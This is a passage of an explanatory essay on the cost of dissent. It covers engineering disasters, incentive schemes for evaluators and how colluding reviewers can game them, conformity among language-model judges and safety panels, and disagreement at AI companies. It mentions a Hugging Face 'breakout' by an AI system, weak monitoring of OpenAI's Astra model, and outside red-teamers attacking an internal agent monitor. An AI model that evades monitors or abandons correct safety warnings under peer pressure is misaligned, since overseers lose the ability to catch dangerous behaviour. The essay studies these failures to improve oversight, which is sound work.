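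Boeing employees known as authorised representatives did much of the certifying, checking the company's designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Their employer's schedule can depend on their approval. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Both accidents began with such a failure. An authorised representative also raised concerns inside the company in 2016. According to Business Jet Traveler's summary of the report, the representative didn't pass these concerns on to the FAA, and they didn't lead to adequate design changes.

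The committee also obtained a November 2016 Boeing survey of these employees. Of the respondents, 39 percent said they had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 percent were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The second figure comes close to directly measuring how risky employees thought dissent was. But it doesn't show that any of the worried employees knew something about MCAS, and without similar surveys from other manufacturers it is hard to tell whether 29 percent is unusual. The FAA later sent Boeing two letters of investigation about possible undue pressure, in June 2019 and March 2020, according to Claims Journal (2020).

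The inquiry found that dissent had also failed at the regulator. The first finding listed in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) is that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". The House report's examples concern rudder cable protection on the MAX and lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787. These examples are evidence that managers gave way to Boeing, but neither issue contributed to the crashes, so we can't judge from the crashes whether the overruled experts were right.

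Boeing's engineers also made mistakes, so managers' refusal to listen was only part of the problem. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) puts "faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers" first among the causes. One assumption was that pilots would react to the fault within four seconds, although a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten in a simulator.

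The table compares what the dissenters in the three cases asked for.

| Warning | What the dissenter wanted | Time before the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Ray's report, October 1977 | A redesigned joint | Over 8 years |
| Boisjoly's memo, July 1985 | A team to fix the seals | 6 months |
| Thiokol's engineers, January 1986 | A warmer day | About 15 hours |
| First request for pictures of Columbia | Photographs | 15 days |
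| Email about MCAS, December 2015 | An answer about a single sensor | Almost 3 years |

Only the redesign would have been very expensive. Photographs and an answer about a sensor would have cost almost nothing, and neither required anyone to agree with the dissenter. Managers often treated doubts as demands to stop, which gave them a reason to ask for much more proof than a closer look should require.

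### The warnings that nobody remembers

All of these warnings come from inquiries into disasters, so it isn't surprising that they look accurate. Suppose that engineers raise a serious written objection before 500 of 1,000 flights, and that two flights end in disaster, both after an objection. An inquiry would find that someone had warned of both disasters, but 498 of the 500 objections would have come before safe flights. Even if the objections were unrelated to the actual risk, there would be about a one in four chance that both disasters followed objections.

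By the morning of the Challenger launch, ice had formed all over the launch tower, and Rockwell, the contractor for the shuttle itself, told NASA it couldn't assure them it was safe to fly. Its engineers feared that flying ice would damage the heat-resistant tiles, but they had no data from launches in such conditions. One thought serious damage unlikely but said he couldn't prove it wouldn't happen. Thiokol had given a similar warning the night before, and the Rogers Commission criticised NASA for again appearing to make a contractor prove that a launch was unsafe.

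The ice played no part in the accident. The Los Angeles Times' *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice* lists ice being drawn into the main engines among the problems that people had anticipated, but that did not happen either. If the joint had held, Rockwell's and Boisjoly's warnings would both now look like excessive caution. Yet if NASA had listened to Rockwell and waited for a warmer day, the delay might have saved the crew for a reason unrelated to ice.

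The Columbia investigators nearly made a similar mistake. Five of the seven known cases of foam coming off that part of the tank were on Columbia's flights, and the Board was ready to fault NASA for missing the pattern. It then realised that Columbia had carried cameras that most other shuttles lacked for years, so there were more pictures of its tanks. Memos about a part that failed are likewise more likely to be found, because nobody searches the archives for warnings about parts that worked. Challenger's booster joint was one of hundreds of components whose failure could have destroyed the shuttle.

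Knowing the ending also changes how strong the evidence looks, an effect called hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they hadn't known it. Comparing cold and warm flights seems obvious now because we know that temperature mattered. In 1985 the engineers were also considering the putty, the leak checks, the size of the rings and how far the joint bent.

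Hindsight can't explain every warning, though. In February 1985 Thiokol told NASA in writing that low temperature made gas more likely to get past the rings. Dated documents like this are much better evidence than what people remember after a disaster. Rockwell's president of shuttle operations, for example, told the Commission that his company had considered it unsafe to fly, but the Commission concluded that what Rockwell told NASA was ambiguous.

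### Dissenters who were wrong, and one who was right

Acting on a mistaken warning can have serious consequences. William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, became famous in 1961 as one of the first doctors to warn that thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for nausea in pregnancy, was causing severe malformations in babies. He later testified for an American family who blamed another nausea drug, Bendectin, for their child's malformed limbs. Most specialists disagreed with him, and in 1980 a panel advising the FDA found no convincing link between Bendectin and birth defects.

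The lawsuits continued, and in 1983 the manufacturer withdrew Bendectin, citing the cost of litigation and insurance. The rate of birth defects didn't fall afterwards. More pregnant women were hospitalized with severe vomiting, and the US had no approved drug for the condition until 2013, when the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients under a new name. In the meantime, an inquiry found that McBride had falsified an experiment on a different drug. He wasn't solely responsible for Bendectin's withdrawal, but his history shows that someone who was right about one danger can be wrong about the next. If anything, his success with thalidomide made his later testimony more persuasive than it deserved to be.

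Honest alarms can also do harm. In 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at an American army base, and officials who feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic had more than 40 million people vaccinated. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can paralyse, for every 100,000 people who received it. Raising the alarm may still have been reasonable, since even a small chance of another 1918 would justify a good deal of preparation. At least one government adviser suggested stockpiling the vaccine and waiting to see whether the virus spread, which would have been less harmful.

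Frances Kelsey, by contrast, had her superiors' support when she questioned the safety of thalidomide at the FDA. In September 1960, about a month after she joined the agency, she received an application to sell the drug in the United States. It was already popular in Europe, but Kelsey thought the evidence of its safety was poor and asked for more. The company contacted her or her superiors about 50 times to press for approval. A chemist and a pharmacologist on the review also had doubts. Early in 1961 Kelsey read a British doctor's letter about nerve damage in patients, and then asked the company to show that the drug was safe in pregnancy. By the end of the year doctors had linked thalidomide to malformations, which affected something like 10,000 children around the world, few of them American.

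The law required the company to satisfy Kelsey that thalidomide was safe. She didn't have to prove it was dangerous, and at first she couldn't have, because she had no evidence of birth defects. Saying no was her job, so she got some unpleasant phone calls but kept her position, and the company bore the expense of the delay. Boisjoly knew far more about the booster joint than Kelsey did about thalidomide, so the burden of proof probably made more difference than the strength of the evidence.

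Kelsey's case is also a selected example. If reviewers can easily delay dangerous drugs, they can delay good ones just as easily, and patients who die waiting rarely know whom to blame. We only know Kelsey was right because other countries sold thalidomide. If every regulator had employed someone like her, the drug might be remembered as a minor example of excessive caution.

### What a fair sample would look like

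A fairer study would start with objections made before anyone knew the outcome. Researchers could collect every written safety objection from the reviews before the shuttle's first 25 launches, including those about parts that never failed. For each one, they would record what the objector knew, what she asked for and what happened to her afterwards. Engineers who didn't know which flight an objection concerned could then judge the strength of its evidence, which would reduce hindsight bias.

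Checking who was right would take more work. When NASA overruled an objection and flew, inspectors could examine the recovered parts for damage, so a safe landing wouldn't automatically count against the objector. When NASA listened and replaced a part, someone would have to test the old one. A study that skipped this test would miss the warnings that prevented an accident. Researchers would also need to ask people, in confidence, about concerns they never raised, and to compare groups where speaking up had minor consequences for the speaker with groups where it had serious ones.

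It is much easier to establish later what people warned about if an institution records objections as people make them. After the Challenger disaster, witnesses disagreed about what Thiokol had said on a telephone call the afternoon before the launch. Judson Lovingood, a NASA manager, remembered Thiokol recommending a delay. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, who was on the same call and decided not to take the matter any higher, remembered only that Thiokol had raised some questions.

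## What happens when evaluators are paid for agreeing with the majority?

Unlike Thiokol, some newer systems pay evaluators for agreeing with one another, usually because they need a great many judgments and have no affordable way to find out which ones are right. A company that wants 100,000 images labelled can't hire an expert to mark every answer, but it can compare each person's answers with everyone else's at little expense. This comparison flags people who click at random, as well as anyone who notices something the others missed.

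### How the rules work

Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, has let clients set how many of a worker's answers must match the ones most workers gave. If too few match, the software rejects her submission and she earns nothing for it. Many clients hire only people with high approval rates, so rejections can also keep her from getting future jobs.

Kleros, an online court that has run on the Ethereum blockchain since 2018, reports more than a thousand cases and more than 760 active jurors. Would-be jurors deposit the court's own cryptocurrency, and a larger deposit gives them a better chance of selection. The side with more votes wins, and jurors in the minority lose part of their deposits to those in the majority (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026).

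Under the rules that Kleros published for setting these amounts, whoever brings a dispute or an appeal pays a fixed fee for each juror, and the jurors on the winning side share all the fees. A juror on the losing side gets no fee and loses a set fraction, called alpha, of the court's minimum deposit. The winning side is decided in the last round of appeal, so it may not be the side that most of a juror's own panel chose.

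The chance of an appeal can make dissent profitable. Suppose three jurors each earn a fee of 10 and risk a deposit of 20. Two vote for the seller and one for the buyer. If the verdict stands, the two each collect 15 in fees and 10 from the third juror's deposit. If an appeal reverses it, the third juror collects all 30 in fees and 40 from the other two deposits. So even if she is certain that the others will vote for the seller, she does better on average by voting for the buyer when she thinks the chance of a reversal is above 25 percent. With no appeals, she would always do better by joining them. But appeals don't protect dissenters if the losing party can't afford one, and the jurors who hear an appeal are also trying to guess what later jurors will think.

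Bittensor is a network in which "miners" supply digital services, such as answers from AI models, and "validators" rate them. Both earn the network's cryptocurrency. A validator earns more if it holds large bonds, or claims on future rewards, in miners that do well, and it builds up these bonds by rating miners highly. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* gives the rule for a validator that departs from the consensus:

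rating that counts = (1 − β) × own rating + β × clipped rating

The clipped rating is the validator's own rating or the consensus, whichever is lower. The consensus is roughly the median rating, with more weight for validators with more money at stake. According to Bittensor's *bonds_penalty*, β is 1 by default. If the consensus on a miner is 0.4 and a validator rates it 0.7, only 0.4 counts towards the validator's bond. If β were 0.5, the amount counted would be 0.55. The rule doesn't clip ratings below the consensus, but a validator that gives a miner such a rating builds a smaller bond and earns less if the miner does well.

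The network needs a rule like this because validators could otherwise profit by giving high scores to miners they own. Bittensor describes it as a defence against minority cartels, and it works only if honest validators hold most of the stake. The rule can also penalise validators who recognise a good miner early. Bittensor acknowledges that in an older version, these validators built up no bond in the miner until validators with at least half the vote had recognised it too. A later version lets them start building bonds before then.

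### What a reviewer would do

Suppose a reviewer thinks a model is 70 percent likely to be dangerous, perhaps because she has read a log that few others have opened. She also thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the majority will answer "safe". If the institution pays her 1 for matching the majority, she expects 0.8 from answering "safe" and 0.2 from answering "dangerous", so she answers "safe". She would give the same answer if she were 99 percent sure of the danger, because her own estimate doesn't enter the calculation. If the other reviewers reason the same way, the overseer learns only how they expect one another to answer.

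Paying her partly for accuracy can get her to report what she knows. Suppose the institution eventually learns the truth, and it bases part of her pay on matching the majority and the rest on being right. She will answer "dangerous" only if matching accounts for less than 40 percent of the total. In this example, a small bonus for agreement therefore does little harm, but a large one stops her from reporting danger, so her review is no longer useful.

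Agreement pay works much better on easy questions. If raters can each tell a cat from a dog 90 percent of the time, and nobody has special knowledge, looking at the picture is the best way to match the others. Random guessing would match them only half the time. Caragiannis and Schwartzbach, in *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors*, analyse payments like those in Kleros and show that they can recover the correct verdict with high probability, provided that jurors who put in more effort understand the dispute better. This is a reasonable argument for using agreement pay to discourage laziness. But agreement pay doesn't help the reviewer a safety panel most needs to keep, a careful one who knows something that most of her colleagues don't.

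### Paying for accuracy

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a person expects to earn the most by reporting exactly what she believes. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known one in 1950 for weather forecasts. In one form, it pays 1 minus the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The table applies it to the reviewer who believes the chance of danger is 70 percent.

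| Probability she reports | Pay if the model is dangerous | Pay if it is safe | What she expects to earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

Under Brier's rule, a reviewer expects to earn the most by reporting the probability she believes, whatever her colleagues think. But the incentive is weak for rare dangers. If she believes there is a 3 percent chance of catastrophe and reports zero, she expects to lose only 0.0009 compared with reporting 3 percent, so she has little reason to spend time on the question. Under a logarithmic rule, which pays the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened, the penalty for calling a real danger almost impossible is much larger. It is infinite if she reports zero and the catastrophe happens, so an institution would need to set a lowest permitted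 answer.

A scoring rule, like a refundable deposit, works only if someone eventually learns the truth. When that is unlikely, an institution can mix in test cases with planted faults and pay reviewers for their accuracy on those. This works as long as the planted faults resemble real ones and reviewers can't tell which cases are tests.

### When nobody learns the truth

In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, a method that pays people for how well their answers predict a colleague's answer. It can reward an answer that most people won't give, even though it sounds like paying for agreement.

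Suppose an institution knows from experience that 20 percent of reviewers see signs of danger in a typical model. If one reviewer sees them, a randomly chosen colleague has a 40 percent chance of seeing them too. If the first reviewer doesn't, the chance is 15 percent. When she answers "dangerous", the institution treats her answer as a forecast of a 40 percent chance that her colleague will also answer "dangerous". When she answers "safe", it uses 15 percent. It pays her by Brier's rule, with the colleague's answer as the outcome.

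A reviewer who has seen the signs expects to be paid 0.76 for answering "dangerous" and 0.70 for answering "safe", so she tells the truth even though her colleague will probably disagree. If the institution instead paid her 1 for matching her colleague, she would expect 0.4 for "dangerous" and 0.6 for "safe", so she would answer "safe".

The calculation assumes that the colleague is honest and that the institution knows all these percentages. It fails when reviewers collude. If they all agree to answer "safe" whatever they see, each earns 0.98, while honest reviewers average 0.85.

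Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in *Science* in 2004, doesn't require the institution to know the percentages. Each person gives her own answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Her answer earns an information score:

information score = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. If 30 percent of reviewers answer "dangerous" and the predicted share was 15 percent, each reviewer who answered "dangerous" scores ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69. Each reviewer who answered "safe" scores ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19. The minority earns more because its answer was more common than reviewers predicted.

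This encourages honesty because someone who has seen signs of danger has reason to think that others have seen them too. In the peer-prediction example, she puts the chance of this at 40 percent, while someone who has seen nothing puts it at 15. She therefore expects the group to underestimate how many people will answer "dangerous", so she expects to score well by giving that answer. A separate prediction score gives people a reason to predict carefully. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise, so someone who predicted 15 percent here would lose 0.07.

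Prelec's proof assumes that respondents start from the same beliefs about how common each kind of evidence is, update them correctly, and expect everyone else to be honest. It also assumes a group so large that one answer barely changes the share of respondents giving each answer. Safety panels are often small, and on a panel of 16, a lone objector makes up about 6 percent. If her colleagues predicted that 15 percent would object, she scores −0.88, even if she is right. The serum rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted, and an objection based on evidence that only one person has seen may not be.

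Reviewers can collude here as well. If they all answer "safe" and predict that everyone will, they each score zero. When the information and prediction scores carry equal weight, an honest panel also averages zero, so colluding reviewers lose nothing on average and avoid the work. A smaller bloc can gain by colluding. Suppose the 30 percent who answer "dangerous" all predict that only 1 percent will. That lowers the predicted share from 15 to about 7 percent and raises their information score from 0.69 to 1.5. Their bad predictions subtract about 0.8, leaving a total of 0.73, compared with 0.62 if they had predicted 15 percent like everyone else. A dozen colleagues who see each other regularly could easily arrange either scheme, although an institution could make this harder by keeping reviewers from knowing who else is on the panel.

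### Panels of language models

Developers increasingly use several language models as a panel of judges, or have them debate before they vote. Nobody pays these models for agreeing, so experiments on them can't show what a bonus or a lost deposit would do. The experiments do show how quickly a correct minority view can disappear even without financial incentives, much as herding hides such views on panels of human experts. Researchers can also have the models repeat the same judgment under different rules.

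In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models factual questions, such as the capital of the country where a landmark stands. After a model had answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer. Qwen3.5-4B then gave in 8 percent of the time, Gemma-4-E4B 25 percent, Qwen3.6-27B 39 percent and Llama-3.1-8B 90 percent. When Ni and Zou hid Qwen3.5-4B's earlier answer from it, its rate rose to 89 percent. They also decoded the models' internal activity and found that models that had given in still represented the unstated fact behind their original answer, such as the country. An overseer who read only the final answers would not see this.

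Conformity rates depend a lot on the setup. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested 12 models on nine tasks. The models adopted a unanimous wrong answer only 13.3 percent of the time, or 6.7 percent if they reasoned first. But a correct ally didn't help them as it helped people in the psychologist Solomon Asch's classic experiments, where one ally cut conformity from about 32 to 5.5 percent. When the researchers assigned the models to groups, a correct ally from the same group as the majority made almost no difference. When the majority came from the model's own group and the ally from the other, conformity rose from 16.7 to 21.4 percent. One dissenter on a panel of models may therefore do little to stop the others from conforming.

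Debate can also remove disagreement without improving the answers. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from different providers judge whether programs were correct, first alone and then after seeing one another's verdicts and reasoning. On the 291 programs where every judge gave a readable verdict in every round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5 to 95.2 percent after one round of debate. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, and 96.3 percent of the changed votes went towards the majority. Before the debate, at least one judge had dissented on about two-thirds of the panel's errors, but by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous.

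Most of this wasn't peer pressure. When Shu asked the judges to reconsider without showing them any other verdicts, unanimity rose by 80 percent as much as it did in the full debate. Hiding the votes during a second round would therefore not have saved most of the dissent. Shu recommends checking the first answers before anyone, model or colleague, asks for a second look. (The 291 programs were easier than average, because the judges' answers were more often unreadable on contested ones.)

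Conformity doesn't always suppress warnings, and it can instead produce too many. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, asked six models whether text was harmful, after showing them a message in which six invented peers gave a verdict. When a model disagreed with the peers, it switched to their verdict 75 percent of the time if they said "unsafe" but only 17 percent of the time if they said "safe." When the peers gave the wrong verdict, the panel flagged every harmless item, compared with 43 percent when the peers abstained. The share of harmful items it missed rose only from 6.3 to 7.7 percent.

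The effect was different when a single invented senior reviewer called harmful text safe. Qwen2.5-7B dropped 99 percent of its correct warnings and Llama-3.1-8B 76 percent, while two of the other models dropped none. Most of the models in these studies are small or well behind the current best, but newer ones weren't consistently more resistant. In Hu and Qu's smaller test of OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini changed 8 to 20 percent of its correct "safe" verdicts under peer pressure, and the later GPT-5.4-mini 12 to 58 percent.

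Even models that never see one another's answers may make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which by a standard formula makes the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On the main test the panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more favourable to panels, finding that a majority vote of three or four models from different families is a good way to select answers. But it also reports that unanimous agreement can be confidently wrong where the models share a misconception.

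### Letting a minority block a verdict

If majorities overrule correct answers, one response is to give the minority more power, but always siding with it can do more harm than good. He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debate 1,754 questions in science, mathematics and common sense. The models split two to one on 686 of them, and the lone model was right in 175 of those cases, about a quarter. Always following the lone model would have corrected those 175 answers but spoiled the other 511, lowering overall accuracy by 19 percentage points.

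Asking another model to decide didn't work either. GPT-4o read the full debates and overturned 70 wrong majorities but also 94 right ones. A small statistical program that He and colleagues used did better. It looked at how the debate had gone, including whether the lone model had kept its position and offered new arguments. It made 39 good reversals and 9 bad ones, raising accuracy by 1.7 points, though most correct minorities still lost.

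A veto is more promising when it stops a verdict without replacing it with the minority's answer. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, had three models check claims against evidence, with the option of answering that the evidence conflicted. By majority vote, the panel correctly labelled 77.3 percent of the 150 claims with conflicting evidence, but wrongly declared 28 of the others true or false. Of those 28 cases, 27 had complete votes, and in 13 of these one model had answered neither true nor false and was outvoted.

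Xu then tried a rule under which a single vote for "conflicting" could block a true-or-false verdict. The panel recognised 18 more conflicts, bringing the share recognised to 89.3 percent, and unjustified verdicts fell from 28 to 15. However, accuracy on 100 claims with clear evidence fell from 78 to 67 percent. This is a good trade-off if a person then reviews the blocked claims, but a poor one if the block is final.

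The right number of votes for a veto depends on how the judges err. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models judge feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the judges approved feedback far too readily, accepting over 96 percent of the good but catching less than 25 percent of the bad. Under majority voting, the panel caught 19.2 percent of the bad feedback. When any four judges could reject an item, the panel caught 30.9 percent and still accepted 95.5 percent of the good feedback.

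About 7.5 percent of the feedback was bad. In a batch of 1,000 items, the four-vote rule would catch about 23 of the 75 bad ones and wrongly reject about 42 of the 925 good ones. Majority voting would catch about 14 bad ones. Whether catching nine more is worth it depends on how much harm a rejection does, as with any warning about something rare. Jain and colleagues also needed human-marked examples to find that four votes worked best. Members of Hu and Qu's panel flagged more than half of the harmless items even when the peers abstained, so a four-vote veto on a panel of 14 such members would block nearly everything.

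A veto can't catch an error that no evaluator objects to. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, more than a quarter of the bad feedback was missed by all 14 judges. The debates that He and colleagues ran had the same problem. Investigating all 686 splits, and finding the right answer whenever a debater had it, would have raised accuracy from 74 to 84 percent and corrected one error for every four investigations. The other 16 percent of answers would still have been wrong because no debater had the right answer to those questions.

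## What does it cost to disagree inside and around AI companies?

Unlike a language model on a panel, someone who works at an AI company may risk her salary, her career and much of her wealth by disagreeing. Most of the public evidence about these risks comes from OpenAI, where several people have described them. It doesn't show whether other companies treat dissenters better.

### Equity in exchange for silence

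When researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to promise never to disparage it. If he refused, he could lose his vested equity, the share of the company he had already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that he refused to sign even though nearly $2 million was at stake. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the clause should not have been in its documents.

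OpenAI may never have carried out the threat, but Kokotajlo couldn't know that when he refused. In the threshold model, the sincere reviewer gains 10 from a correct warning, so a flat cost above 10 keeps her silent even when she is certain of the danger. For many people, $2 million would be well above that threshold. The promise also bound people who had already left, who are otherwise the freest to speak, and it covered true criticism as well as false.

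Kokotajlo's case is public because he refused to sign, so we can't learn from it how many colleagues signed and then kept something important to themselves. OpenAI later released most former staff from the promise, so a researcher could compare what they published in the year before the release and the year after. This would be a rough test, since press interest in OpenAI also grew.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "Right to Warn". According to Sayidali and colleagues, they complained that sweeping confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking about the risks they saw. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes their claim that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The signers asked companies to drop non-disparagement agreements that cover risks, to let staff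 raise concerns anonymously with the board and regulators, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

Confidentiality rules are easier to justify than non-disparagement rules, because they keep staff from publishing details of how a company trains or guards a model, which rivals and attackers could use. But evidence that a model is dangerous often consists of those details, so an employee who follows the rules may be able to say that she is worried but not explain why.

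### A dismissal in January

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for whistleblower protection, stress that she had objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety weeks earlier. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex, which she flatly denies.

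The timing is suggestive but weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose half of a company's 200 safety staff have raised an objection in the past two months, and the company dismisses ten of the 200 a year for unrelated reasons. About five of those dismissals would still follow an objection within two months. A better test would compare the dismissal rates of people who object and similar people who don't, but outsiders have neither figure. Opposing a major launch is rarer than raising a routine objection, so coincidence is a somewhat less likely explanation here. Still, this is a single case, and the two sides disagree about its central fact.

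### Three dismissals in the autumn

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. A week later the three published a four-page letter, and each posted a separate explanation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) covers most of what they said, and ABC News adds details about Balesni.

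| | Job | Own account of the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Investigated the Hugging Face breakout and was OpenAI's technical contact for METR | OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He says that talking to METR was his job. |
| Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company gave her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT staff to remove it but they hadn't finished doing so. |
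| Balesni | Investigated the breakout and worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring | He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety above its near-term interests. The letter describes him as having removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. |

The three fired researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). They denied telling The Information, a news site, about concerns over how well the company could monitor its Astra model. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or reducing outside auditors' access.

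OpenAI replied on 9 October that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It described a pattern of misconduct by all three to Fortune, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

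OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it or which rule forbade sharing it. Outsiders also don't know whether colleagues who did similar things kept their jobs. If they did, that would be the best evidence of selective enforcement. Employers often have legal reasons not to publish details of a personnel case, and OpenAI's investigators may have found things that the three left out of their posts. But the three published their account under their own names, where OpenAI could contradict it point by point.

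Korbak's account and OpenAI's conflict less than they first seem to. A company could dismiss someone for the way he shared information with an evaluator and sincerely believe that the dismissal had nothing to do with speaking out. But Korbak's job was to share information with an evaluator. For people in that position, only the company can interpret the rules that separate mishandling information from telling an outsider too much bad news.

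One fear expressed in the letter had not come true by late October. An employee of METR and one of Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR published the results on 22 October. But much of the work may have predated the dismissals, so the publication is only weak evidence about what access METR will get in future.

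### What a colleague learns from a dismissal

The three wrote that talk about their dismissal, inside and outside the company, had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Whether or not that is accurate, the threshold model suggests why colleagues could become afraid even if OpenAI's account is entirely true.

Suppose losing her job would be a loss of 50 for the reviewer, on the scale where a correct warning is a gain of 10 and a mistaken one a loss of 2. If she thinks a warning carries a 1 percent risk of dismissal, her expected loss from that risk is 0.5, and she speaks once she is 21 percent sure of the danger. Then she sees three colleagues escorted out for reasons nobody explains to her and raises her estimate of the risk to 10 percent. Her expected loss from dismissal is now 5, and she waits until she is 58 percent sure.

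OpenAI would limit the damage if it told its staff which rule the three had broken. A cautious employee could then follow that rule and keep objecting. Without that explanation, she has to avoid anything that resembles what her colleagues did, including proper conversations with outside evaluators. Wang publicly drew the same conclusion, warning that those who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

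This argument still assumes that staff would react in a certain way. The direct testimony comes from people whom OpenAI dismissed, who have an interest in showing that the dismissals did harm. Kokotajlo had used similar words two years earlier, after he too had left. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who were trying to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Former staff know the company well and probably hear from friends who stayed, so their reports deserve some weight, but they can't say how many people are keeping quiet or about what.

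### What leaving does to the people who stay

Some dissenters leave voluntarily. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, while judging current models to be low-risk. Anthropic therefore doesn't seem to forbid staff from publicly giving high estimates of extinction risk. Employees may risk more by accusing the company of irresponsibility, which Coxon did when resigning.

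By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports (October 2026). On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

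The economist Albert Hirschman described the main objection to this advice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The people who care most about an organisation's decline may be the first to leave, and the organisation then loses their complaints. OpenAI has already had one large wave of departures. In the 2024 interview, Kokotajlo estimated that its AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to about 16, and he suspected that many who left believed, as he did, that the company was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it.

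The effect of the departures depends on who left. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 of the original 30 people would have objected to an unsafe release, and that OpenAI picks three people at random to review each model. A review team would then have a 28 percent chance of containing no objectors. If 14 people leave and 5 of them are objectors, that chance barely changes, to 29 percent. If 8 of the 14 are objectors, it rises to 65 percent. A company can hire replacements, but those who have read about the departures may be less inclined to object than the people they replace.

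People who leave also lose access to the internal logs they would need to keep track of what worried them, and because the field moves fast, their knowledge soon goes out of date. Staff who threaten to leave together may have considerable influence, because experienced researchers are hard to replace, but they lose that influence once they go.

Bengio's advice makes more sense if a company ignores its internal objectors. Their presence then mostly lends the company credibility, and the public is better off if they leave and criticise it freely. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement supports leaving, since publicity led the company to change those agreements. Whether objectors should stay or leave depends on how often internal objections change a company's decisions, but outsiders rarely see the ones that succeed. For example, they can't easily tell whether a release was delayed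 because a safety researcher objected or because the engineers were late.

### Who pays the outside evaluator

An outside evaluator doesn't risk her job the way an employee does, but she can still lose access, and her employer can lose the next engagement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in a company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The post also announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access much like an employee's, and that Anthropic was working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

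METR meets the financial half of that standard fairly well. It took no payment for its largest study of Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. An evaluator with that much money from elsewhere can risk annoying a company, while a small firm with one large client may not be able to.

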